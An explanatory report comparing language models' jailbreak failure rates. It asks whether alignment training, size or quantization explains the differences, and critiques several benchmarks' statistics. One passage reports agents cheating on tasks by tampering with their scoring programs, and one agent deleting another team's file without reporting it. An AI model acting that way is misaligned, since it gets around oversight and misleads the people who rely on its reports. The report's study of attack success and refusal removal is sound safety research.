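# Does alignment training explain safety differences between language models better than size or quantization?

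## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some give harmful answers, such as instructions for making a poison, more often than others. Two models of about the same size, running at the same numerical precision, can differ several-fold in how often they do so. A common explanation is that the models differ in alignment training, the part of development in which developers train a model for safety, and that size and precision matter much less.

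Stated carefully, the claim is that among models of similar size and precision, differences in safety failure rate come mainly from differences in alignment training. The safety failure rate is the share of test prompts to which a model gives an unsafe response. The claim is causal. For example, suppose two models have 8 billion parameters each, and one fails five times as often as the other. If the claim is true, most of that gap would have disappeared if the worse model had received the other's alignment training and nothing else had changed.

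The condition "of similar size and precision" means that neither property can explain a safety difference between the two models, whatever effect it has elsewhere. The remaining alternatives to alignment training are the text each model first learned from, the rest of its later training, its internal design, the settings and hidden instructions under which it runs, and errors in the scoring. The claim that alignment training explains safety differences *better than* size or quantization requires a further comparison, between how much the failure rate changes when a developer changes the alignment training and how much it changes when someone changes the number of parameters or bits. Evidence about why matched models differ may not settle which of these changes has the larger effect, and vice versa.

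The closest published claim is in *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which ran 46 tests on 121 models and concluded that above roughly 4 billion parameters "alignment strategy — not size — drives a model's safety profile". "Alignment strategy" is broader than "alignment training" as used here, because it includes all of a model's later training, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The paper's evidence on size also rests on an overall score that averages nine areas, such as factual accuracy, privacy and the security of generated code, so it only partly reflects refusals of harmful requests.

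### Safety failures and over-refusals

An invented example shows how the usual measures relate to each other. A tester sends two models 200 harmful requests, many worded to avoid a refusal, and 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled, out of 200 | 12 | 60 |
| Attack success rate | 6% | 30% |
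| Harmless requests refused, out of 100 | 20 | 3 |
| Over-refusal rate | 20% | 3% |

The attack success rate is the safety failure rate on harmful requests. The safety failure rate also covers prompts that ask for nothing harmful but could still get an unsafe answer. Suppose the tester adds 100 messages from people who describe chest pain, and Model A responds to three of the messages with dangerous advice. Its safety failure rate is then 15 out of the 300 prompts that test for unsafe answers, or 5%.

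Model A fulfils 6% of harmful requests and Model B fulfils 30%, which is five times as many. Equivalently, Model A handles 94% of them safely and Model B 70%, which sounds like a smaller difference. In this report, "several-fold" always refers to the ratio of failures.

Over-refusal should be reported alongside the failure rate, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero and be useless. Deniz and colleagues found some trade-off in real models, with a correlation of −0.39 between scores for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and scores for answering harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 had the highest score on their safety-alignment tests, 99.3 out of 100, but refused about a third of harmless queries. The claim covers only failures, so a developer can do well by its measure with a model that is simply more cautious about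 everything.

### Parameters

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations on numbers that represent words. Other numbers, called parameters, control the connections inside the network, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025). Nobody knows in advance which values will work, so developers start with random ones. The model then predicts the next word of a text trillions of times, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely.

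The parameter count is the number of these learnable values, which most writers also call weights. An "8B" model has about 8 billion. The developer chooses the number before training, and it doesn't indicate what the model learned.

Size may still affect safety even if alignment training explains the differences between models better. *Frontier Model Safety*, a commentary from Failure-First, a project that tests models with adversarial prompts, says, "Safety is not a function of scale." Its comparison is weak support for that statement and could be cited as evidence that bigger models are safer. The largest model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, was one of the safest, and the smallest, with 230 billion, had the highest attack success rate.

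Other evidence counts directly against the strong version of the claim but is compatible with the careful one. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, where the models share their later training, Deniz and colleagues recorded an overall score of 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters and 73.4 at 4 billion, but only about 3 more points up to 27 billion. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports no consistent scaling law for size and safety, but adds that in most open-source families the larger models tended to be more vulnerable to attack. If failures rise with size in some families and fall in others, the average effect of size can be near zero even though size matters in every family.

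### What happens when someone quantizes a model

Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, which requires rounding each weight to the nearest value in a much smaller set. Developers usually release each weight as a 16-bit number, which allows 65,536 different patterns, while 4 bits allow only 16.

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, sets out how this works in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. In its simplest 4-bit format the software cuts the weights into blocks of 32 and chooses one scale, *s*, for each block. It then replaces every weight *w* with an integer *q*:

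*q* = round(*w* / *s*), limited to the range from −8 to 7

When the model runs, the program recovers an approximate weight by multiplying back, *s* × *q*. Suppose the largest weight in a block, ignoring signs, is −0.80. A scale of 0.10 puts that weight exactly on the lowest of the 16 levels. Five weights from such a block would come out like this:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
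|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 5.7 | 6 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| −0.26 | −2.6 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.78 | 7.8 | 7 | 0.70 | −0.08 |

Most errors are no larger than half a step, which is 0.05 here. The last weight has a larger error because its nearest level would be 8, which is not on the grid. The small weight of 0.04 is rounded to zero. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels and roughly halves the step. By Kurt's approximation, this cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter.

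Quantization saves a lot of memory. Eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a little for the scales. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures in llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation work out to about 16.1 gigabytes for the 16-bit file and 4.9 for a common 4-bit format labeled Q4_K_M. The 4 is the nominal bit width, the K marks a family of formats with a more elaborate block structure, and the M stands for "medium", a compromise between compression and fidelity. The format uses more bits for some weights than for others, so the average is 4.89 bits per weight.

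Rounding this much mostly doesn't wreck a model. Kurt ran Llama 3.1 8B through five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following. The average score was 69.5 at 16 bits and 69.2 in Q4_K_M. Results like these encourage the belief that quantization is harmless, the other strong claim that people confuse with the careful one.

The belief is false for safety as a general rule. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format. In Q4_K_M and the finer llama.cpp formats, refusal rates moved by less than 3 percentage points, as judged by a language model. AWQ and GPTQ are two other 4-bit methods, which use sample text to decide how to round. Of 11 models compressed with them, seven had refusal rates fall by 12 to 68 points while the measured quality of their text held steady or improved. "The same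 precision" therefore has to mean the same method as well as the same number of bits.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested models on a set of 1,067 hard safety questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 93.1% safely at 16 bits and 93.3%, 89.5% or 84.4% at 4 bits, depending on the quantization method. Mistral 7B, which is nearly the same size and which they describe as unaligned, scored 84.8% at 16 bits, about the same as Llama with the worst 4-bit method. They also tested a version of Llama that had been edited to remove its refusal behaviour, with its size and precision unchanged, and it scored 63.3%.

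The worst 4-bit method raised Llama's failure rate from about 7% to 16%, while the edit that removed refusals raised it to 37%. The edit's larger effect favours alignment training as the explanation, but deliberately removing refusals is an extreme intervention. It shows how far safety behaviour can move at a fixed size and precision. How much of the ordinary gap between two developers' models comes from alignment training remains open.

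### From pretraining to alignment training

Pretraining sets most of a model's parameters by training it to predict the next word, and produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as a web page might. It has learned from whatever its training text contained, including anything about poisons. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which largely determines which requests the model refuses.

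Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce those responses, still by predicting one word after another. To train the model for safety, the developer includes some harmful requests paired with refusals.

After that, many developers train the model on preferences. They collect two responses to the same prompt, mark one as better, and train the model towards the better one. Direct preference optimization trains the model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, first trains a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer, and then trains the language model to get high rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes both methods and a newer variant that replaces the reward model with a fixed rule. Such a rule can check whether the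 answer to a mathematics problem is right, so this variant suits tasks with checkable answers better than judgements about harm.

Post-training is short compared with pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. If the claim is right, most of the safety difference between models comes from part of those nine days.

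It is hard to say which fraction, because alignment training is seldom a separate step. Developers mix safety examples into data that serves other purposes. In the post-training recipe that *OLMo-Detect* covers, for example, "Safety and Non-Compliance" is one subset among several. The order of the stages also varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of six base models and their post-trained versions, OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before preference optimization, then a final alignment stage. One version of OLMo 3 skipped supervised fine-tuning. Anyone who compares two finished models is therefore comparing their whole training recipes, of which safety examples are one part.

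### What the label leaves out

Someone who downloads a model to run at home sees a file name such as "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Q4_K_M", which gives the model's family, size and storage format. "Instruct" indicates that the model had some post-training, but the user can't tell from the name how many harmful requests the training data included or what the developer counted as a good response to them.

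The information is often missing. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most developers of downloadable models publish only the final weights. A few fully open projects, including Olmo and Apertus, also release the training data and intermediate versions. Deniz and colleagues say there are over a million public models and note that regulators and users lack standard tools for assessing them.

The size and bit width in a model's label may also be becoming less informative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that since January 2025, improvements in ability have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Safety testing often leaves out bit width. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) observes that evaluations usually treat compression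 as a fixed implementation detail, although companies routinely compress the models they deploy.

If the claim is right, a hospital choosing between two 8B models at the same precision should ask how each developer trained its model to handle dangerous requests, and should test both models if it gets no answer. A regulator who sorted models by parameter count would put the safest and least safe 8B models in the same class. If the claim is wrong and the safety gap between models comes mostly from, say, the pretraining text, a developer who copied a rival's safety training would close little of that gap.

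## How much do models of similar size differ in safety?

Models of about the same size can differ hardly at all or more than tenfold in how often they give unsafe responses, depending on the models and the test. The most detailed figures come from *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, which researchers at Huawei published in January 2026. They tested 32 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from 13 families. The models had between 3 and 235 billion parameters and came out between September 2023 and December 2025.

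### How the Huawei researchers scored the models

The researchers took about 22,000 prompts from five public test sets: AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench, SorryBench and StrongREJECT. They gave each model the prompts unchanged, then again under four attack settings. They ran every model with its default settings.

Another language model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, labelled each response safe or unsafe nine times, and the majority label became final. This removes much of the randomness, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that Qwen3Guard makes every time. Many of the tested models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a response counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful content.

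For the overall ranking, they took each model's worst result on each test set and averaged the five:

score = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ + *w*₅) / 5

Here *w*₁ is the highest attack success rate the model reached on the first test set under any setting, and so on. A model that failed on 1% of a set's prompts in four settings and on 60% in the fifth would get 60 for that set. The score therefore estimates how a model would do against someone who tries several attacks and keeps the best one, not how it would do in ordinary use.

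Some models fail far more often under attack. One attack raised the failure rate of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 0.6% to 96.5%. Without an attack, it would look like one of the safest models available, but its family ranks among the three most vulnerable.

The scoring also slightly disadvantages "hybrid" models, which can run with written-out reasoning on or off. The researchers attacked these models in both modes and kept the worst result from either, so a hybrid had about twice as many chances to do badly.

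### Pairs of similar size

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B ranked safest of the 32 models. The researchers report an average lead over other models of up to 55% (apparently percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper) and name Seed-OSS-36B among the models it beat. Both are hybrids, so the scoring treats them alike. But they are not close in size, because Seed-OSS-36B has nearly twice as many parameters.

The detailed SorryBench results include models that are closer in size. The table gives the percentage of responses that the judge model labelled unsafe under two of the attack settings, with reasoning switched on. The setting in the last column is much more effective against most models.

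| Model | Parameters | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| openPangu-Embedded-7B | 7B | 10.7% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8B | 9.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 30B | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 16.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 22.5% | 39.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36B | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 80B | 5.8% | 10.5% |

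Models of similar size often differ widely in safety, but some pairs from different developers barely differ. Among the four models with 30 to 36 billion parameters, the highest failure rate is about 11 times the lowest under the weaker attack and about 3 times under the stronger one. The failure rates of the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters differ by less than a factor of two under the weaker attack and are nearly equal under the stronger one.

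Which model is safer can also depend on the attack. Seed-OSS-36B failed less than half as often as Qwen3-32B under the weaker attack, but somewhat more often under the stronger one.

The best-controlled comparison is between Qwen3-30B-A3B and its 2507 version, which Alibaba released a few months later with the same number of parameters. The later model failed about one-eighth as often under the weaker attack and less than half as often under the stronger one. Most of the other pairs consist of models from different companies.

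Large safety gaps remain between these models whether size is measured by total parameters or by parameters in use. The two measures differ for models with "A3B" in their names, which use only about 3 billion of their parameters for any one word, a design called mixture of experts. Qwen3-32B is a dense model, which uses all of its parameters every time. Qwen3-30B-A3B is similar to Qwen3-32B in total parameters, but in parameters used per word it matches Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, whose failure rate under the stronger attack was less than a third as high.

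### Family, size and post-training

The three safest families in the ranking were GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3, and the three most vulnerable were Seed-OSS, Mistral and the models DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model. Newer models were often safer. Ministral-3-14B, from December 2025, had a 40.2% lower attack success rate than Mistral-7B, from 2023, although it is also twice the size. But the 7-billion-parameter openPangu model from September 2025 did worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was more than a year older.

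The Huawei researchers plotted failure rates against parameter counts and found no consistent link between size and safety. The larger model was safer in the Gemma family, but safety got worse as size increased in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families. The Gemma trend is based on only two models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS also has only two sizes. The plot is good evidence that buyers comparing models across the whole market can learn little about safety from size, but weaker evidence about what would happen if one developer made the same model larger.

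The post-training results bear more directly on the claim because the model's size stays fixed. To improve reasoning, DeepSeek further trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, on R1's reasoning. As a side effect, the model's failure rate under one attack on AdvBench rose from 7.9% to 58.6%.

Distillation didn't always have this effect. In the table above, the version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek distilled failed less often than Qwen3-8B itself under the weaker attack. But among Mistral's 14-billion-parameter models, the version trained for instructions was consistently safer than the one trained for reasoning.

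The researchers compared rankings and plots and concluded that reasoning ability, training data and training methods matter more to safety than size and architecture. They didn't estimate how much of the spread each factor accounts for, which would have been hard with 32 models that differ in many ways at once. Training data and methods also include much more than alignment training. The Llama result shows that post-training can produce a sevenfold gap at a fixed size, but it gives no reason to think that the gap between models such as GPT-OSS-20B and Seed-OSS-36B has the same cause.

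### A pair in which each model is safer

Which of two models is safer can depend on the kind of failure a tester counts. On the August 2026 leaderboard of aiXamine, Deniz and colleagues give these scores out of 100 to two models of nearly the same size:

| | Gemma4-31B (Google) | Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak robustness | 73.6 | 99.5 |
| Safety alignment | 97.4 | 85.6 |

Each score is an average over several tests, most of which measure roughly the percentage of responses that pass. Read as failure rates, the jailbreak scores are about 26% for Gemma and 0.5% for Qwen, so Gemma's rate is about 50 times Qwen's. On safety alignment, the rates are 2.6% for Gemma and 14.4% for Qwen, so Qwen's is more than five times Gemma's.

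The jailbreak score averages three tests, and the safety alignment score averages more test sets, on subjects such as harmful language, misinformation and ethics. A company that expects determined attackers might reasonably choose Qwen, and one that expects mostly plain requests might choose Gemma.

This reversal is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim, in which one developer did more alignment training than the other, because more training of the same kind should have improved both scores. The reversal could arise if the two companies trained their models against different things, but the scores don't establish that.

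Deniz and colleagues also tested how much their overall ranking depends on the weight given to each area. They re-ranked the models under six sets of priorities and 10,000 random weightings. The broad tiers were stable, but the order within a tier changed with the weights. Large differences in overall rank are therefore fairly reliable, while small ones may reflect only the choice of weights.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

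On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for buyers, released a Safety Index covering 56 models. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the Index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common adversarial techniques. The Index concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and the abuse of children. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political leanings, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

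The Index score is a weighted mean of two numbers: the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses and the percentage of harmless requests that it answers. Refusals of harmful requests count for more. The score thus penalizes over-refusal, but it also makes gaps in failure rates look smaller. Take the two invented models from the previous section. Model A refused 94% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones, while Model B refused 70% and answered 97%. If refusals counted twice as much as answers, the scores would be:

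A: (2 × 94 + 80) / 3 = 89.3

B: (2 × 70 + 97) / 3 = 79.0

The fivefold gap in failures becomes a difference of about 10 points in index scores, so index scores can't replace failure rates for judging whether models differ several-fold.

The Index also can't establish whether safety varies with size. Artificial Analysis plots safety against a measure of the models' intelligence, which is a poor substitute for parameter count because developers now get much of the improvement in their models from post-training.

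The testing conditions also differ between open and closed models. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own interfaces, but ran open-weight models locally without any safety classifier (a separate program that blocks harmful requests or responses). The company wanted to imitate what a motivated attacker could do with each model, and the difference is realistic for that purpose because an attacker who downloads a model can leave out the classifier. But the difference is a problem for explaining why models differ, because a closed model may get a high score thanks to a classifier that isn't part of the model.

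Artificial Analysis therefore distinguishes between refusals by the serving interface and refusals by the model. Only the model's refusals can be credited to alignment training. The Huawei researchers saw both kinds in a smaller test of commercial models. Under attack, GPT-5.2 failed on 0.2% of AdvBench prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 3.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast on 7.3%. The OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly wrote refusals. An additional safety mechanism returned error messages for Grok, so its fairly low failure rate is weaker evidence of how xAI trained the model.

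### Agents that cheat

The same week, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with results on agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with access to files and other tools. Whitehead (2026) reported on 2 December, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that open-weight models fared worst.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its reward-hacking test measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

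Across 20 models, the rate of cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four open-weight models did poorly, with rates between 16.6% and 44.1%, but the two worst models on this benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 (50.9%), are both closed.

Chance can't explain the gap between the best and worst models, but the ratios between the better models are much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, five times the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Even if Astra's measured rate were exactly right, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to almost 10.

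The gap between two models also varies by benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but the gaps were smaller in Gray Swan's tests of jailbreaks that seek help with weapons. For chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 5.7% of the time against Neon and 1.4% against Astra, about a fourfold gap. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%, about a twofold gap.

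The ranking changes again for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against these attacks.

Gray Swan's tracker is good evidence that current models differ greatly in safety, but it can't show that models of equal size do, because it gives no parameter counts and the leading closed developers don't publish them. Size might explain the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, since Google uses the name "Flash" for its faster and cheaper models. But that model also belongs to an earlier generation than the Gemini 4 models, which scored between 8.0% and 19.5%.

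### One model, several failure rates

The rate of unsafe responses can differ about threefold even within one model, with the same weights. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Qwen3-32B with no added attack gave unsafe responses to 7.0% of SorryBench prompts with reasoning off and 21.9% with it on. Part of the increase comes from counting harmful reasoning as a failure. If only the final answers counted, the rate with reasoning on would be 13.3%, still almost double the rate with it off.

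This setting can reverse comparisons between models:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 21.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 12.3% |

With reasoning off, the larger Qwen model is slightly safer than the smaller one, and GLM-4.5-Air is the least safe of the three. With reasoning on, the larger Qwen model is the least safe and GLM-4.5-Air is the safest. Testing only with reasoning off could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about size from testing only with it on.

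The interface a user connects through can matter even more. The Huawei researchers sent AdvBench prompts to DeepSeek V3.2 through two interfaces from its developer. With no attack, the model failed on 1.7% of the prompts through one interface and 40.6% through the other.

Models of equal size still differ in safety. With the same prompts and reasoning on, one version of Qwen3-30B-A3B failed eight times as often as the other. But it is hard to infer the cause of such a gap by comparing finished models. The Huawei researchers noticed that the safest models they tested used a mixture of experts, but they didn't attribute the safety to that design because the developers' safety data and training methods weren't comparable. The same objection applies to attributing it to alignment training.

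## What does it show that a model's maker predicts safety better than its size?

Researchers can compare many models to see which property best predicts the failure rate, although comparing just two finished models can't show why one is safer. Failure-First's *Safety Training Return on Investment* compares 21 models from 12 "providers" (the companies behind the models). The provider accounted for 65.3% of the variance in attack success rates, and parameter count for 1.1%. Failure-First calls this its strongest quantitative evidence that "safety training investment, not scale, determines jailbreak resistance".

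This finding is the most direct statistical argument that alignment training explains safety differences better than size, but it has two weaknesses. With so many makers and so few models, chance alone would produce most of the makers' 65.3% share. Makers also differ in much more than alignment training, so even a large and certain share wouldn't show that alignment training caused the safety differences.

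### How to compute a share of variance

Variance measures how widely a set of scores spreads around its average. The starting point is the total sum of squares: subtract the overall average from each model's failure rate, square the result, and add up the squares. The share that belongs to a grouping, such as makers, is called eta-squared:

η² = SS(between) / SS(total)

SS(between) is what the sum of squares would be if every model had exactly its maker's average failure rate. In an invented example, three makers have released two models each:

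| Maker | Failure rates | Maker's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20% | 15% |
| B | 20%, 40% | 30% |
| C | 40%, 50% | 45% |

The overall average is 30%. The total sum of squares is 400 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 400 = 1,200. If each model had its maker's average, the sum would be 225 + 225 + 0 + 0 + 225 + 225 = 900. Eta-squared is therefore 900 / 1,200, or 75%.

Size is a number, so it doesn't sort the models into groups. The researcher instead draws the straight line that best predicts the failure rate from size, and computes R-squared:

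R² = 1 − SS(residual) / SS(total)

SS(residual) is the sum of the squared distances between the models and the line. R-squared is 0 if the line predicts no better than the overall average, and 1 if every model lies on the line.

Eta-squared is the same quantity for a regression that gives each maker its own level, but the two shares aren't directly comparable. Grouping by 12 makers gives the regression 11 differences to adjust, while the line has only one slope, and a more flexible regression tends to fit a small sample more closely. If every maker had only one model, each model's failure rate would equal its maker's average, and eta-squared would be 100% even if the failure rates were random.

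Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves how large the share will be on average when the true share is zero:

expected share = (*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

*n* is the number of models, and *k* is the number of groups for a grouping or 2 for a straight line. Soch's proof assumes normally distributed errors, but for a grouping, randomly shuffling the maker labels among the models gives the same average. In the invented example, chance alone would give makers an average share of 2/5, or 40%.

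### Failure-First's figures after an adjustment for chance

Failure-First used a language model to judge whether each response complied with a harmful request. It included only models with at least 20 usable results and excluded versions that someone had deliberately modified to stop them from refusing. The 21 remaining models ranged from 1.2 to 671 billion parameters.

If neither a model's maker nor its size had any connection with safety, an analysis of 21 models from 12 makers would still be expected to attribute 11/20 (55%) of the variation in safety to maker and 1/20 (5%) to size. Maker's share would tend to be about eleven times that of size by chance. Failure-First's headline result is that maker is 57.5 times more predictive than size.

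A standard adjustment removes the part that comes from flexibility:

adjusted share = 1 − (1 − η²) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k*)

For makers this gives 1 − 0.347 × 20/9, or about 23%.

| | Maker | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Published share | 65.3% | 1.1% |
| Average share from chance alone | 55% | 5% |
| Adjusted share | 23% | −4% |

A negative adjusted share means that the property predicted worse than a random one would on average, and in practice it counts as zero. The ratio of 57.5 therefore no longer holds, because 23% cannot be divided by zero.

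The adjusted form of eta-squared is called epsilon-squared, and *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* (Peres, 2025) describes it as a bias-corrected version. A similar measure, omega-squared, gives 22% here. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019) notes that both still have some bias, so 23% is a better estimate than 65.3% but not an exact one.

The need for a correction is well known. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends epsilon-squared or omega-squared because the uncorrected measure overestimates the effect size, especially in small samples. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* describes the difference between the corrected and uncorrected measures as typically small. That is true when each group has many members, but Failure-First had fewer than two models per maker on average.

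Some evaluations of language models do make the correction. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) uses omega-squared because its sample was small. It uses the shares only to rank the factors, and doesn't test for significance, because its observations weren't independent.

Even the 23% could easily be luck. The usual test divides the explained variance by the unexplained variance, after allowing for the number of groups and models. With the formula in The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Statistical significance test for the coefficient of determinantion*, the result is:

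F = (0.653 / 11) / (0.347 / 9) ≈ 1.54

If makers had no effect on safety, a value of 65.3% or higher would still occur about 26% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Soch's formula in *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* gives chance results a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so 65.3% is also less than one standard deviation above the chance level of 55%. Failure-First published a p-value for size, 0.64, but none for makers.

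The makers still differ. The 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's attack success rate is 5.2% to 15.1%, and Nvidia's is 33.1% to 50.5%, so chance in the sampling of responses can't explain the gap between them. But 21 models are too few to estimate how much of the variation among models in general is between makers.

The models are also too few to rule out an effect of size. In Failure-First's regression, the attack success rate falls by 0.6 percentage points with each doubling of parameters. Judging from the p-value, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 3 points to a rise of roughly 2. Over the three doublings from 8 to 64 billion parameters, the change could be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 6. Failure-First acknowledges that detecting an effect of 2 to 3 points per doubling would take more than 60 models. It still concludes that safety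 and scale are approximately unrelated, but failing to detect an effect with so few models doesn't show that there is none.

### Problems with the underlying data

The most serious caveat that Failure-First lists is that it tested different providers on partly different prompts. If one company's models got easier prompts, the analysis would attribute the difference to the company. The project later became more cautious about what its success rates mean. Song and Jones (2026), writing about its public catalogue of models, warn that the rate is not a safety ranking or a verdict on the company, and that it doesn't generalize beyond the project's prompts.

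The grouping isn't purely by maker either. The largest group among the ranked providers, with 728 results, is "ollama", a program for running models on one's own computer. This group may therefore mix models from several companies.

Some of the sizes must be guesses. The sample includes models from Anthropic, which doesn't publish parameter counts, and lists GPT-4o mini at 8 billion parameters, a figure OpenAI hasn't published. DeepSeek R1 is listed at its total of 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion for each word. Random errors in the sizes would pull the fitted slope towards zero, making size look less important than it is.

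Failure-First also subtracts both shares from 100% and presents the remaining 33.6% as variation within providers and sizes. This subtraction isn't valid, because the shares come from separate calculations and can overlap. If one provider made only small models and another only large ones, the same difference in failure rates would count towards both shares.

A model's maker doesn't fully explain its safety, because models from the same company can differ widely. Attacks succeeded against OpenAI's three models 51.7%, 40.7% and 15.3% of the time. That 36-point range is wider than the gap of about 30 points between the averages for Anthropic and Nvidia, the most and least resistant companies. Nvidia's models with 9, 12 and 30 billion parameters had similar attack success rates, between 35.9% and 40.8%. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model never complied in 21 attempts, while its 123-billion-parameter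 model complied 29.5% of the time. Failure-First suggests that the smaller model may have been unable to parse the more complex attacks.

Other researchers can't easily check any of this. Wedd writes in *Failure-First*, a draft paper on the project's benchmark, that the materials are in a private repository open only to certain institutions under a non-disclosure agreement.

### Different estimates from the same project

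In a separate analysis of 15 providers, which also counted partial compliance as a success for the attacker, Failure-First put the provider's share at 29.5%, less than half of the other figure. Failure-First reports this result as non-significant (p = 0.290). Working back from that p-value gives an adjusted share of about 6%. Failure-First still compared the unadjusted 29.5% with about 2% for size and concluded that provider explains 15 times more.

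A third analysis is more favourable to the argument. Failure-First grouped 57 models by family and calculated an intraclass correlation of 0.416. This measure estimates how alike the members of a group are, and unlike eta-squared, it doesn't rise automatically with more groups. Families may therefore account for around 40% of the variance. But the project gives no confidence interval, and its comparison figure for size comes from only 24 models.

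Estimates normally differ somewhat, because a share of variance depends on which models are in the sample. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the tested model accounted for 20% of the variance on one measure when the sample mixed ordinary models with models whose refusals had been removed, and for 51% and 81% when the sample included only one of these kinds. So no single percentage can measure how much makers matter in general.

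Failure-First kept the most dramatic figure in its summaries. Its paper *The Scale of the Problem* states that "Provider Matters 57 Times More Than Model Size" without any of the caveats. It also mixes two analyses, pairing a correlation of −0.140 between size and success rate, from 24 models, with an R-squared of 0.011, from 21. The two figures don't match, because the square of −0.140 is about 0.020.

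### A better-designed comparison

Diep (2026), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, avoided several of these problems by giving every model the same test. Diep, a researcher at Google, ran 16 open-weight models from seven makers through one hosting company. Diep instructed each model to be a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a restaurant owner or a classical musician, then asked it four questions about itself, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge and expertise.

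The study collected 12,800 responses by running every combination of 16 models, four roles and four questions 50 times. Another language model labelled each response by whether it acknowledged that the speaker was an AI. These labels matched Diep's own on 94.9% of the 177 responses available for comparison.

Models of similar size differed widely in how often they disclosed being an AI. Among those with 10 to 30 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 13.6% of responses for Mistral Small to 70.4% for GPT-OSS-20B.

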